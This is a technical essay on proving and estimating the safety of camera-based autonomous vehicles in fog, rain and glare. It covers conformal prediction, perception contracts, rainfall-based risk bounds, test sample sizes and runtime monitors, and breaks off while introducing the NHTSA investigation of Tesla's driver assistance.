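With one number per run, a 95% bound on a whole braking run takes 19 recorded runs. Bounding each of the run's 238 steps separately would take at least 4,759, because each bound would need a confidence of about 99.98% to guarantee 95% overall.

The method assumes that the new run and the recorded runs are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. Runs recorded in a dry summer and a new run in November fog do not meet this assumption.

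In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to the difference between the estimated and true state, so they need no image model. One of their tests is Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must gain momentum on one hill to climb another. A perception network estimates the car's position from an image. The researchers blurred the images and recorded 4,000 runs, using half to set the error bounds and half to test them.

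Because the errors depended strongly on the car's position, the researchers divided the track into regions and gave each its own bound. With seven regions and a target of 95%, the errors stayed within the bounds for the whole run in 95.2% of test runs. The computed ranges of possible positions were about a fifth narrower in total than those from the best method that sets bounds by time step, but the analysis took 256 hours instead of 48.

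Geng, Waite and colleagues present the blur as a change from the network's training conditions, but the runs that set the bounds had the same blur. If those runs had used sharp images, the guarantee would not have applied to blurred ones. An engineer who needs a margin for fog therefore has to record runs in fog.

As with Christensen and colleagues' threshold, the permitted failures may include every run in a rare condition, such as fog with a low sun. A guarantee of 99.9% requires at least 999 runs, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest difference among them. An engineer can instead calibrate separately for each combination of conditions, so that many clear days do not hide the errors in fog. A 95% guarantee for each of the twelve combinations of cloud, road surface and street lighting in the earlier example requires at least 228 runs in total.

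### Perception contracts

With a perception contract, an engineer first finds what perception error the system can tolerate and then checks whether the perception network stays within it, rather than measuring the error and then attempting a proof. Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues developed an early version of this method in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021). For each true state, they define a set of permitted perception outputs. They learn the centre of each set from data and choose its shape and size so that the closed loop is safe for every output in it.

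Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a map M from each state to a set of outputs, with two requirements:

- Conformance: for every state and every condition that the contract covers, the real perception output lies in M(s).
- Correctness: the system is safe if perception may return any output in M(s).

If correctness and conformance both hold, and the contract covers every state the system can reach, the real system is safe. These conditions apply directly to the perception output, so no image model is needed to link the state to the estimate. A program can prove correctness, but conformance has to be checked on samples when perception uses a camera and a large network.

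Li, Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. They varied the intensity of the ambient light and the angle of a spotlight representing the sun. Their program computes which states the aircraft can reach under a candidate contract. If any are outside the permitted approach path, it divides the starting states, removes lighting conditions that cause large perception errors, and fits a new contract.

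After twelve rounds the program had a contract under which the aircraft stays on the path. The remaining lighting conditions did not form a box. They excluded bright ambient light at certain sun angles, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the markings. Dimmer ambient light at the same angles caused no difficulty.

The contract held for 92.4% of the samples, above the researchers' target of 90%. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence required about 34,500 samples. The researchers then simulated 30 landings in the remaining conditions, all of which stayed on the permitted path, whereas eight out of ten landings in the removed conditions strayed from it.

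These results suggest that the contract separates good lighting from bad, but they do not prove that the landings are safe. Conformance requires every output to satisfy the contract, and 7.6% of the samples violated it. Even in the 30 successful landings, 410 of 30,000 outputs fell outside the contract, or nearly 14 per landing. One landing left the set of states the program had computed as reachable. If the true failure rate were 9%, 30 landings in a row would still be safe about 6% of the time.

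Miao and colleagues use a contract in reverse while the car is driving. From each perception output, a network estimates the set of states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of them. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the true state always lies in the estimated set. On test data, it did so 91.2% of the time, so the proof's condition was not always met.

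The correction made the car safe in 33 of the 45 combinations with fog or rain, and those runs took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In each of the other 12, the logged true state was outside the estimated set. All 12 were in the four heavier kinds of fog and rain, where the correction failed in a third of the combinations. The correction therefore failed repeatedly in the weather where it was most needed, despite an average above 90%.

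A contract also depends on where its samples come from. Li, Yang and colleagues state that their method makes sense only if the distribution of samples stays the same in operation. Miao and colleagues trained their network on 5,000 samples from 20 simulated weather settings, so it has the same limitation. Peper and colleagues observed in 2025 that nobody had studied such methods when the distribution of images changes.

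### Checks in the place of use

A more direct check compares the image model's output with real photographs taken where the car will drive. For each photograph, the engineer records the car's state and the sun's height, and g generates an image from the same numbers. Unlike Ghalan and colleagues' method, this check needs no matched pairs of clear and foggy photographs, because g can generate a matching image for any recorded state.

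If the engineer fixes the margin e at 0.8 metres in advance, records 300 approaches, and finds that the distance estimates from the two kinds of image never differ by more than e, then the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approaches exceed the margin. The 300 approaches must be a random sample of those the car will make. Neither Akinwande and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues have run such a trial. The first group names training on real camera images as a next step, and the second suggests a statistical bound on the difference between the simulated and the real path.

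Peper and colleagues check a new environment by comparing its error rates with those in their model, which gives a range for the probability of each error instead of a single value. Suppose the range for one error is 5% to 10%, and the engineer finds 20 such errors in 200 images from the new environment. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 45% probability that the true rate lies in the range. The safety guarantee then applies to the new environment with only 45% confidence. In tests on a synthetic task and on Mountain Car, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. It needs samples from the new environment, so it cannot assess weather that has not yet occurred there.

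### Guarantees that depend on a world model

The same difficulty affects a broader proposal for AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier derives from a safety specification and a world model. The world model should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, and over-approximate those effects where feasible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its research directions but cautions that sound models of this kind "remain challenging to construct". Dalrymple and colleagues had already partly answered this concern by noting that the model only has to describe as much of the world as the specification and the system's use require. For the braking car, the model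 does not need to reproduce every leaf on a tree as long as the distance estimate comes out right. The model still has to be accurate to within a known margin in every condition in Ξ, and Akinwande and colleagues have no formal guarantee of that even for one car, one road and one obstacle.

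## From a worst-case guarantee to the risk in real conditions

A proof over Ξ can show that a car stops in time under every condition in the set, but anyone deciding whether to put the car on the road also needs to know how often it will hit something. Suppose a braking run starts in a verified cell and the proof itself contains no mistake. A collision then requires one of two things to go wrong. Either conditions leave Ξ during the run, or they stay inside Ξ and the image model or the equations of motion are wrong by more than the proof allows. Therefore

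P(collision) ≤ P(conditions leave Ξ) + P(conditions stay in Ξ and a model is wrong)

The terms on the right are the probability that conditions leave Ξ and the probability that the models are not accurate enough. The proof rules out a safety violation only when neither happens.

Suppose conditions leave Ξ in 2% of runs and a model is wrong in another 0.5%. The bound is then 2.5%, or one run in 40. This is pessimistic because it counts every such run as a collision. If tests show that the car hits the obstacle in 5% of the runs outside Ξ and in 10% of the runs with a model error, the risk is

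0.02 · 0.05 + 0.005 · 0.10 = 0.0015

or 0.15%. None of these four numbers comes from the proof. A wider Ξ lowers the exit probability, but it can raise the model-error probability if the added conditions are harder to imitate.

Aviation safety targets may require very low failure probabilities. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The failure it guards against is classed as minor, with a permitted rate of one in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and arrives at a limit of 2 missed signs per 10,000 flights for the network. A bound of 2.5% is 125 times this limit. Pai defines a network's failure probability as the total frequency of the inputs it gets wrong. A list of ranges does not give these frequencies, and Pai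 treats a careful description of them as a key part of defining the ODD.

### How often rain exceeds a limit

Weather records can supply some of these frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes rainfall statistics because heavy rain weakens radio signals. ITU (1994) divided the world into climate zones and listed the rain rates that each zone exceeds for a given share of the time. These are the rates for four of the zones, in millimetres per hour:

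| Share of time | Time per year | Zone E | Zone K | Zone N | Zone P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 hours | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.3% | 26 hours | 2.4 | 4.2 | 15 | 34 |
| 0.1% | 9 hours | 6 | 12 | 35 | 65 |
| 0.03% | 2.6 hours | 12 | 23 | 65 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 53 minutes | 22 | 42 | 95 | 145 |

A vehicle limited to light rain (up to 2.5 millimetres per hour) would be outside its limit for about 26 hours a year in zone E and more than 88 in zone N.

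Suppose an engineer has a proof for rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, the limit in the Capri trial. Rain exceeds that rate between 0.03% and 0.1% of the time in zone E and more than 1% of the time in zone P. If braking runs are spread evenly over the year, rain is the only condition that leaves Ξ, and the model-error probability is 0.05% in both zones, the bound on the risk is at most 0.15% in zone E and more than 1.05% in zone P. The bound is at least seven times as high in zone P, even though the car, the networks and the proof are the same.

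The model-error probability would probably differ too. An image model may be less accurate in rain of 8 millimetres per hour than in dry weather, and a car in zone P drives in such rain more often.

These figures use the share of time a condition is present as the share of runs that encounter it, which is nearly right for a 12-second run. If downpours take up 1% of the time and last ten minutes each, about 1.02% of such runs encounter one. An hour-long trip has about a 7% chance of encountering one, because a downpour can begin at any point during the trip.

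Staying below a rain limit also doesn't guarantee that the image model is right. In *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024), the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory report that rain falling at the same rate can weaken a radar beam by very different amounts, depending on drop size. They also aimed a lidar, which measures reflected laser light, at three identical targets 16, 53 and 69 metres away. The same weather strengthened the signal from one target, weakened it from another and hardly affected it from the third. These examples include no camera results, but the two organisations expect the same difficulty with every type of sensor. An image model that describes rain only in millimetres per hour cannot represent such differences, so some runs inside the limit will belong to the model-error term.

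### Coverage of several conditions together

The exit probability depends on all the conditions in Ξ together. Coverage is the share of real operating conditions, weighted by how often they occur, that lies inside the set. Suppose Ξ is a box with five conditions, each of which is inside its interval 99% of the time. The coverage of the box depends on how the exceptions overlap:

- If the exceptions never coincide, they take up 5 · 1% = 5% of the time, and coverage is 95%.
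- If the five conditions are independent, coverage is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%.
- If all five conditions always leave their intervals together, coverage is 99%.

No form of dependence can take the coverage outside the range from 95% to 99%. In general, for conditions that are inside their intervals with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ coverage ≤ the smallest pᵢ

Assuming that the conditions are independent gives almost the lowest possible coverage for a weather box, because independent rare events seldom coincide. The true coverage is probably somewhat higher, because storms bring heavy rain, thick cloud and poor visibility together. But an engineer who has only a separate record for each condition can't claim more than the lower limit.

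Guaranteeing 99% coverage from separate records requires each of the five conditions to be inside its interval 99.8% of the time. For rain in zone P, this means raising the limit from 12 millimetres per hour to between 34 and 65. Joint records, with every condition measured at the same moments, can avoid much of this widening.

High coverage does not mean low risk, because the conditions left out may be the most dangerous ones. The car that crashes only in fog with a low sun can be proved safe over a set that omits exactly this combination. That set has 99.9% coverage, yet the car still crashes in one run out of a thousand.

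### Why the frequencies are uncertain

The conditions that determine the exit probability are rare, so records contain few examples of them. Suppose dense fog occurs at a site on one day in 200. If days are independent, a full year of records has a 16% chance of containing no such day. Real fog tends to persist from one day to the next, so a fog-free year is even more likely, and a single bad week is more misleading about how often fog occurs.

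An annual average can also be wrong for the hours when the vehicle operates. If conditions are outside Ξ for 1% of the year, and all of that time falls in three winter months, they are outside Ξ for 4% of those months. A shuttle that runs only in those months therefore has four times the annual exit probability. If the fog forms mainly before eight in the morning, a shuttle that starts at nine avoids most of it.

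Old records may no longer describe the present climate. ITU (2025) replaces the zones with digital maps, but the maps for land are based on monthly rainfall totals from 1951 to 2000. If heavy rain has since become more frequent at a site, an exit probability calculated from those maps is too low. Using only the last ten years would reduce this problem but leave even fewer examples of rare weather.

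An engineer can allow for these uncertainties by giving a range for the exit probability. If the records support anything from 0.05% to 0.3%, the risk bound should use 0.3%.

### Tests in proportion to use

Another approach bases the whole safety claim on these frequencies. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that only statistical analysis can settle how well a trained network works. A network generalises from examples and will always make some mistakes, which an engineer cannot fix by correcting a faulty line of code. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence against the network. Its failure rate in use matters more, and tests measure that rate only if they include each situation about as often as it occurs.

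Wiesbrock illustrates this with a network that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and reports 86%. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the network's accuracy is 90.7%. The pooled error probability for bright and dark taxiways depends on the mixture of images in the same way.

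For a vehicle, the mixture includes every relevant combination of weather, light, road and traffic. Wiesbrock describes it with a probabilistically extended ontology. The ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. It divides the ODD into classes such as "snow, cold, morning", and the extension gives each class a probability. Nobody could enter a probability for every combination, so the engineer specifies two simpler things and a program computes the rest.

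The engineer first specifies, for each property separately, how often each value occurs. Weather services publish figures for rain and fog, and each season takes up a quarter of the year.

The engineer then describes how the properties depend on one another. Some dependencies are strict, such as the rule that it doesn't snow in warm weather. Suppose it snows 10% of the time and is cold 30% of the time. Treating the two as independent would put snow and warm weather together 7% of the time. With the rule, all the snow has to fall in cold weather, so the combinations are:

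| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10% | 0% |
| No snow | 20% | 70% |

Other dependencies are looser, such as the tendency of temperature to rise until midday and then fall. The engineer draws a curve F(t) for the typical temperature at time t. The program then picks the joint distribution with the smallest average distance between the temperature and F(t), among those that preserve the separate frequencies of times and temperatures. This is an optimal transport problem, for which standard solvers exist. Another setting adds noise, so that a cold midday remains possible.

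This saves a lot of work, but it replaces measurements of rare combinations with a modelling choice. If dense fog and a very low sun each occur 1% of the time, they could occur together anywhere from never to 1% of the time, and the engineer's choice of curve and noise setting determines which figure the model gives. Wiesbrock argues that even a rough statistical model is better than none, and reports that such models did much better in earlier experiments than test plans that only combine values systematically. That is a good reason to use the models to choose tests, but a weaker reason to trust a probability of one in 10,000 that they produce.

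The same description can correct tests that have already taken place. The first tester's results become representative when the cats count for 4/7 of the total and the dogs for 3/7:

4/7 · 95% + 3/7 · 85% = 90.7%

The dogs' share of the corrected figure is then based on only 100 pictures, so the figure is less certain than one from 1,000 representative pictures. If a test set contains no fog, weighting cannot show how the system performs in fog.

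A low average failure rate over representative conditions can still hide a high rate for one group. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that may fail to detect a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. A system could meet this target on average while failing to detect people with dark skin twice as often as the target allows. He therefore requires the target to hold for each group separately. An engineer can do the same for weather by setting a maximum failure rate in fog as well as overall.

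### How many trials a small failure rate needs

Suppose an engineer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a car fails in fewer than one run in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of n independent runs without a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. The claim requires this chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The engineer therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a single failure. With one failure, the number rises to about 47,000.

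A car that is safer than required may still fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that also limits the chance of rejecting such a car. Limiting both this chance and the chance of accepting a car that fails at the permitted rate to 5% requires about 315,000 runs.

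The runs also have to be independent and representative. Thirty thousand approaches on the same foggy night provide much less information than 30,000 spread over several years. One car making ten approaches a day would need about eight years to complete them. A simulator is much faster, but the result then depends, as the proof does, on how closely the simulator's images match those of the real camera.

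Representative testing gives little information about any single rare condition. Of 30,000 runs, only about 30 would be in fog with a low sun. If the car passes all 30, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about one in ten such runs. That bound is enough for the overall claim, because such runs are rare, but not for someone who regularly drives in fog with a low sun.

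### Proof or statistics

Pai points out that a network which has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. A verifier can therefore prove facts about it, as Akinwande and colleagues did for 6,536 cells of the grey braking grid. So Wiesbrock goes too far in claiming that a network's statistical nature restricts its evaluation to statistical methods, but is right that such a proof doesn't give a failure rate on the road.

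A worst-case proof can also fail because the set includes conditions that never occur, such as heavy rain from a clear sky. An engineer may then make the car brake earlier or drive more slowly than necessary. Representative tests never include such conditions, so these conditions can't affect the results.

The proof is more useful than a test result when the frequencies of the conditions change. Suppose a car is safe in rain up to 10 millimetres per hour but collides in 10% of runs in heavier rain. In zone E, where heavier rain falls at most 0.1% of the time, the car collides in at most one run in 10,000. In zone P, where heavier rain is more common, it collides in more than one run in 1,000. A test result of "one in 10,000" from zone E is wrong by a factor of ten or more in zone P, while a proof for rain up to 10 millimetres per hour remains valid in both.

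The proof does not make the car any safer in zone P, because the extra collisions all happen outside Ξ. To predict them, the engineer needs the failure rate in heavy rain from tests and the frequency of heavy rain in zone P from weather records. The risk bound therefore combines statistics, which estimate the probabilities of leaving Ξ and of model error, with a proof that covers the conditions inside Ξ and replaces tens of thousands of trials.

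### Sets that hold a chosen probability

Some researchers combine the approaches by choosing a set that contains, say, 99% of what will occur and protecting the system against everything in it. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues do this for systems whose equations of motion are unknown in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026). They train a network to predict the next state and use conformal prediction to put an interval around each prediction. A reachability program then checks whether the system stays safe for every state in those intervals. The guarantee is probabilistic because the intervals may not contain the true state.

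Lee, Han and Chung measured how much less cautious a controller can be with such a set in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026). They simulated a car that follows another and must satisfy a condition on the gap and the difference in speed. The uncertain quantity is how hard the leading car brakes. It can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, so a worst-case controller must always allow for that much. Lee and colleagues instead set the limit from 10,000 recorded braking values. They permitted a 20% chance of violating the condition within ten steps of 0.01 seconds, and required 85% confidence that the recorded values had given a large enough limit.

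| Method | Braking allowed for, on average | Trials that met the safety target |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from records | 1.56 m/s² | 52.23% |
| Limit from records, with a correction | 2.10 m/s² | 99.97% |
| Worst case | 8 m/s² | Not reported |

The correction allows for the chance that a given set of records contains unusually gentle braking. With this correction, the following car may accelerate 5.90 metres per second squared more than the worst-case controller permits in the same situation.

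Much of this gain comes from the simulation's assumptions. Lee and colleagues drew a new random value for the leading car's braking every hundredth of a second, and most values were small. Braking harder than 7 metres per second squared occurs about once in 2.4 million draws. Emergency stops may also be rare on a real road, but each one lasts for seconds, so hundreds of draws in a row would be extreme. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not directly cover draws that depend on earlier ones, or a change in the distribution. A guarantee that allows a 20% chance of violation within a tenth of a second is also far weaker than a road vehicle would need.

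An engineer can choose Ξ in the same way, by setting limits that contain 99.9% of recorded weather, and then attempt a worst-case proof. The exit probability is then about 0.1% if future weather resembles the records.

### Guarantees for distributions near the recorded one

A distributionally robust guarantee relaxes that last requirement by covering every probability distribution within a stated distance β of the recorded one. It therefore allows for some change in the distribution while still taking account of how often conditions occur. One way to measure the distance is by the largest change in any recorded condition needed to turn one distribution into the other. If every recorded visibility shifts by at most 20 metres, the new distribution is within 20 metres of the recorded one.

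Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use this distance to reduce the problem to counting near misses. Let m be the safety margin in a run, such as the distance left when the car stops, with a negative value for a collision. Suppose a change of one unit in the conditions changes m by at most L. Then for every distribution Q within β of the recorded distribution P,

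P_Q(m < 0) ≤ P_P(m ≤ L · β)

This holds because every run under Q has a counterpart under P whose conditions differ by at most β. If the run under Q ends in a collision, its counterpart has a margin of at most L · β.

For example, suppose that each metre of visibility changes the stopping margin by at most 5 centimetres, and β is 20 metres. The engineer simulates 10,000 runs with the recorded weather and counts every run in which the car collides or stops within a metre of the obstacle. If there are three such runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the car collides in fewer than 0.08% of runs under every distribution within β of the recorded one.

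Cherenson and colleagues built a controller on this principle. At each step it simulates many possible futures and finds the latest moment the vehicle could switch to a cautious backup plan and still have an acceptable chance of staying safe. In a simulated task with two obstacles and a permitted failure rate of 10%, it kept the vehicle safe in 96% of runs, compared with 4% to 28% for four other methods. These percentages come from 25 starting positions, so the controller failed once, and its true failure rate could be as high as about 18%. For two of the other methods, the researchers also counted a run as unsafe when the program found no solution.

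The guarantee assumes that the true distribution lies within a known distance β of the recorded one, that the limit L is known, and that a backup plan with its own safety guarantee exists. In the obstacle task, the researchers themselves created the difference between the distributions, so the first assumption was true by construction. For a simulated racing car and a fighter jet, they found it difficult to construct and verify backup plans, so they used hand-designed ones. The guarantee also applies to each decision separately, and the chance of an error accumulates over a run. None of the tests used camera images.

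The engineer often has to guess β. A larger value protects against more change but makes the system more cautious. When Cherenson and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.5, the average time to reach the goal rose from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

This kind of distance works well for small shifts in every condition, such as those caused by an instrument that reads 20 metres too high, but poorly for a change of climate. Rain exceeds 22 millimetres per hour for 0.01% of the time in zone E and 145 millimetres per hour for the same share of the time in zone P, so β would have to be at least 123 millimetres per hour for a guarantee based on zone E's rainfall to cover zone P. With β that large, the guarantee would also have to cover distributions in which every dry day has a cloudburst instead.

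## Detecting when conditions leave the verified set

A car proven safe for visibility down to 100 metres may drive into fog where it can see only 60. The proof does not apply there, so the developer needs a runtime monitor to check whether conditions are still inside Ξ, and a fallback for when they are not. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) describes this as a normal use of an ODD for vehicles, in which the vehicle operates safely within defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (2026) applies the same rule to robots controlled by a language model. If a hospital bars a robot from a crowded corridor at certain hours, the guarantees lapse when it enters during those hours, even if it can steer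 well.

The car has to measure or infer the lighting and weather conditions, compare them with the verified limits, choose a response, and carry it out until it is safe. Each step takes time, and a failure at any step leaves the car driving without a guarantee.

### How much margin the limit needs

Suppose a visibility sensor can be wrong by up to 20% of the true value in either direction, and the proof requires at least 100 metres. When the true visibility is just under 100 metres, the sensor may show almost 120. The car may therefore accept only readings of 120 metres or more. (If the error is up to 20% of the reading instead, the limit is 125 metres, because 0.8 · 125 = 100.)

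This rule also rejects some conditions that the proof covers. At a true visibility of 140 metres, the sensor may read only 112 metres, which makes the car stop unnecessarily. Every possible reading is high enough for the car to continue only when true visibility is at least 150 metres.

A reading describes the moment of measurement, but the car needs the guarantee until it has stopped. Suppose visibility falls by at most 5 metres per second. The car takes up to one second to obtain a reading and react, then brakes from 20 metres per second at a moderate 4 metres per second squared, which takes another five. Visibility can fall by 30 metres in those six seconds. If q is the sensor's relative error, V₀ the limit in the proof, r the fastest fall in visibility and τ the time until the car is safe, then

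lowest acceptable reading = (1 + q) · (V₀ + r · τ) = 1.2 · (100 + 5 · 6) = 156 metres

| | Lowest acceptable reading | True visibility at which the car can always drive |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor, instant stop | 100 m | 100 m |
| Sensor error of 20% | 120 m | 150 m |
| Sensor error and six seconds of worsening | 156 m | 195 m |

The permitted set is therefore much smaller than the verified one.

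No margin of this kind is enough for a sudden fog bank. In the earlier example, visibility fell from 2,000 to 100 metres over 50 metres of road, which the car covers in 2.5 seconds at this speed. If visibility keeps falling, the car is outside Ξ long before it stops. The developer then needs to get warnings from further ahead, for example from a roadside weather station, or lower the car's speed wherever fog banks form.

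Another option is a separate safety argument for the fallback. The car in this example needs 70 metres to react and stop. If it has already established that those 70 metres are clear and will stay clear, it can stop without using the camera. But stopping does not always make the car safe, because a car standing in a traffic lane in thick fog could be hit from behind.

### Measuring the weather or judging the image

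Rain, light and visibility sensors measure the quantities the engineer used to define Ξ, so the car can compare a reading directly with a limit. An engineer can also find a sensor's error by testing it against a more accurate instrument. The main weakness is that a sensor on the car may measure only the air around the car, while the camera's view depends on the air ahead. These sensors also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to measure, so a rain gauge, for example, does not react to smoke.

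Other monitors examine the camera image, or the activity inside the perception network, and raise an alarm when it looks unlike the training data. They may detect smoke or mud on the lens even if nobody listed those conditions in advance. They can also help when conditions are inside Ξ but the image model is wrong, which a rain gauge cannot detect. But an unfamiliarity score has no physical unit, and a normal score does not establish that visibility is above 100 metres.

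Christensen and colleagues exclude neural detectors of unfamiliar inputs from their method because such a detector would need its own training, its own safety argument and, in their approach, its own ODD. Physical sensors seem the better basis for a guarantee over named conditions, with an image monitor as an addition. A car that stops when either the sensors or the monitor raises an alarm misses fewer dangerous conditions but also makes more unnecessary stops.

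### Learning a monitor from simulated runs

Engineers can also train a monitor to recognise trouble from whatever the system is able to observe. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, drew training data for monitors from simulated scenes and used a taxiing aircraft as an example. In 2022 Torfah and his co-workers turned this approach into a way of learning what they call monitorable ODDs. It treats the system as a black box, so it works for a network of any size:

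1. Simulate the system under many conditions. Record the observations that will also be available in operation, and whether the system stayed safe.
2. Learn a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD.
3. Compare the monitor's predictions with further simulations. Where they disagree, use the disagreement to improve the monitor, and repeat.

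The researchers tried the method on an example from automated driving. They define the ODD as the conditions under which the learned component does not endanger the system, so simulation determines its limits. This could help an engineer discover that a car fails in fog with a low sun. But the limits are then only as good as the simulator and the choice of runs, whereas a proof over Ξ fixes the limits first, so the monitor only has to check whether conditions are within them.

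*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) points out that a reaction that begins only at the violation often comes too late, which is why prediction matters. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether visibility is below 250 metres and then whether it has dropped by more than 10 metres in the last second. Unlike a fixed margin, which always has to allow for the fastest drop, such a monitor could let a car continue in steady haze at 200 metres but stop it when visibility is falling quickly past 200 metres.

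The monitor's own information may also be wrong. Torfah (2025) gives the example of an aircraft on its landing approach whose monitor estimates the risk of hitting vehicles on the ground. The monitor depends on sensors and a perception module, so it has to account for their uncertainty.

### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is an alarm raised while conditions are inside Ξ, and a missed detection is a failure to raise one while they are outside. Suppose conditions leave Ξ in 2% of runs, as in the earlier risk calculation, and both error rates are 5%. In 10,000 runs, the monitor detects 190 of the 200 exits and misses 10. It also raises 490 false alarms in the other 9,800 runs, so 72% of its alarms are false. If the fallback always works, the monitor reduces unprotected exits from 2% of runs to 0.1%. But a driver who learns that most alarms are false may start to ignore them.

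Even a small false-alarm rate per image can add up over a braking run. If the rate is 0.1% per image and errors are independent, about 21% of braking runs, which have 238 images each, would include a false alarm. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce that percentage, but it would also slow the response and therefore require a larger margin.

The region that Christensen and colleagues built from recorded conditions can serve as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a condition falls outside it. In their aviation tests, this monitor would have raised false alarms at 41% of the test points inside the known ODD for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one. Their published percentages imply that it would have missed less than 0.3% of the points outside the ODD for the vertical system and less than 1.4% for the horizontal one, although it missed 4.2% of those in the artificial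 hole. None of these figures concerns weather.

### Changing the controller instead of stopping

Some systems have to keep operating after they leave their ODD. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for changing the controller at that point. The method divides the ODD into situations, such as "no vessels of type A, few of type B, short time to collision" for an autonomous ship. Simulations give the probabilities of moving from each situation to another or to a failure, which form a Markov chain like the one for the taxiing aircraft.

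During the voyage, a program updates these probabilities from what the ship observes and recalculates the risk of failure. If the risk exceeds its limit, the program blocks the situation with the worst violation and recalculates. In the ship example, blocking a situation means making an emergency stop. The program could block at most four situations.

Vázquez and colleagues tested 20 variants with randomly altered probabilities. A fixed controller violated a safety requirement in all of them, while the adapted controller met both requirements in 14. The requirements were very lax, however. One was only that the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations stay below 95%. The model also leaves out anything that happens after the ship enters a blocked situation, which lowers the calculated risk whether or not a real ship could stop there safely.

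The 14 successes measure adaptation, not detection, since the ship must already be able to detect other vessels, tell the two types apart and estimate its distance from the nearest one. Vázquez and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and acknowledge that a system might not be equipped to detect that it has left its operational design domain (ODD).

### When the camera has to detect the fog

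If the camera is the only forward-facing sensor, the car has to detect fog using a sensor that fog impairs. The contrast of one unfamiliar object is not enough to distinguish fog from clear air. Suppose an object 50 metres away has a contrast of 0.2 with its background in the image. It may be a pale object in clear air, or a nearly black one with a true contrast of 0.9 in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, since only 22% of the contrast remains over that distance.

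Two similar objects give more information than one. If identical lane markings lie 20 and 50 metres ahead, the further one has about 41% of the nearer one's contrast in this fog and nearly the same contrast in clear air. The program can calculate the visibility from this ratio without any data on the paint. But it has to find both markings first. In thicker fog the further one may disappear, and the image then looks like a road with no second marking.

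A monitor that checks for unverified conditions may fail on the same images as the perception network. Suppose the network misses an obstacle in 10% of foggy approaches, and a monitor using the same camera misses the fog in 10%. If the errors are independent, both happen in 1% of approaches. If the same images cause both errors, both happen in 10%, and the monitor flags none of the approaches in which the network misses an obstacle. An engineer therefore has to measure how often the two fail together in fog, because testing each separately does not show this.

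Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid the circularity by basing safety on other sensors. A large network interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network chooses the action using these numbers and readings such as lidar distances. Before deployment, a verifier looks for regions of sensor readings where the action is safe whatever numbers the large network sends. During operation, a program checks whether the current inputs lie in a certified region and, if they don't, replaces the action if it is unsafe. Actions inside a certified region go ahead unchanged. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations and few interventions across their simulated environments, and they ran one of the trained policies on a real robot without retraining it.

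The certificate itself is probabilistic and allows a small share of the region to be unsafe. If that share is 0.1%, the region fills 90% of the input space, and the robot visits no part of the space more than five times as often as even coverage would imply, their bound on unsafe steps is

0.001 · 0.9 · 5 = 0.0045

or 0.45%. The bound also assumes correct sensor readings. Weather affects lidar too, so a road vehicle that relied on lidar would still have to establish when to trust it.

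### The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision, uses only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla has not publicly claimed a worst-case proof relevant to this case, but FSD needs the same chain of detection and response, with the driver as the fallback. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how FSD copes with glare, fog and airborne dust.

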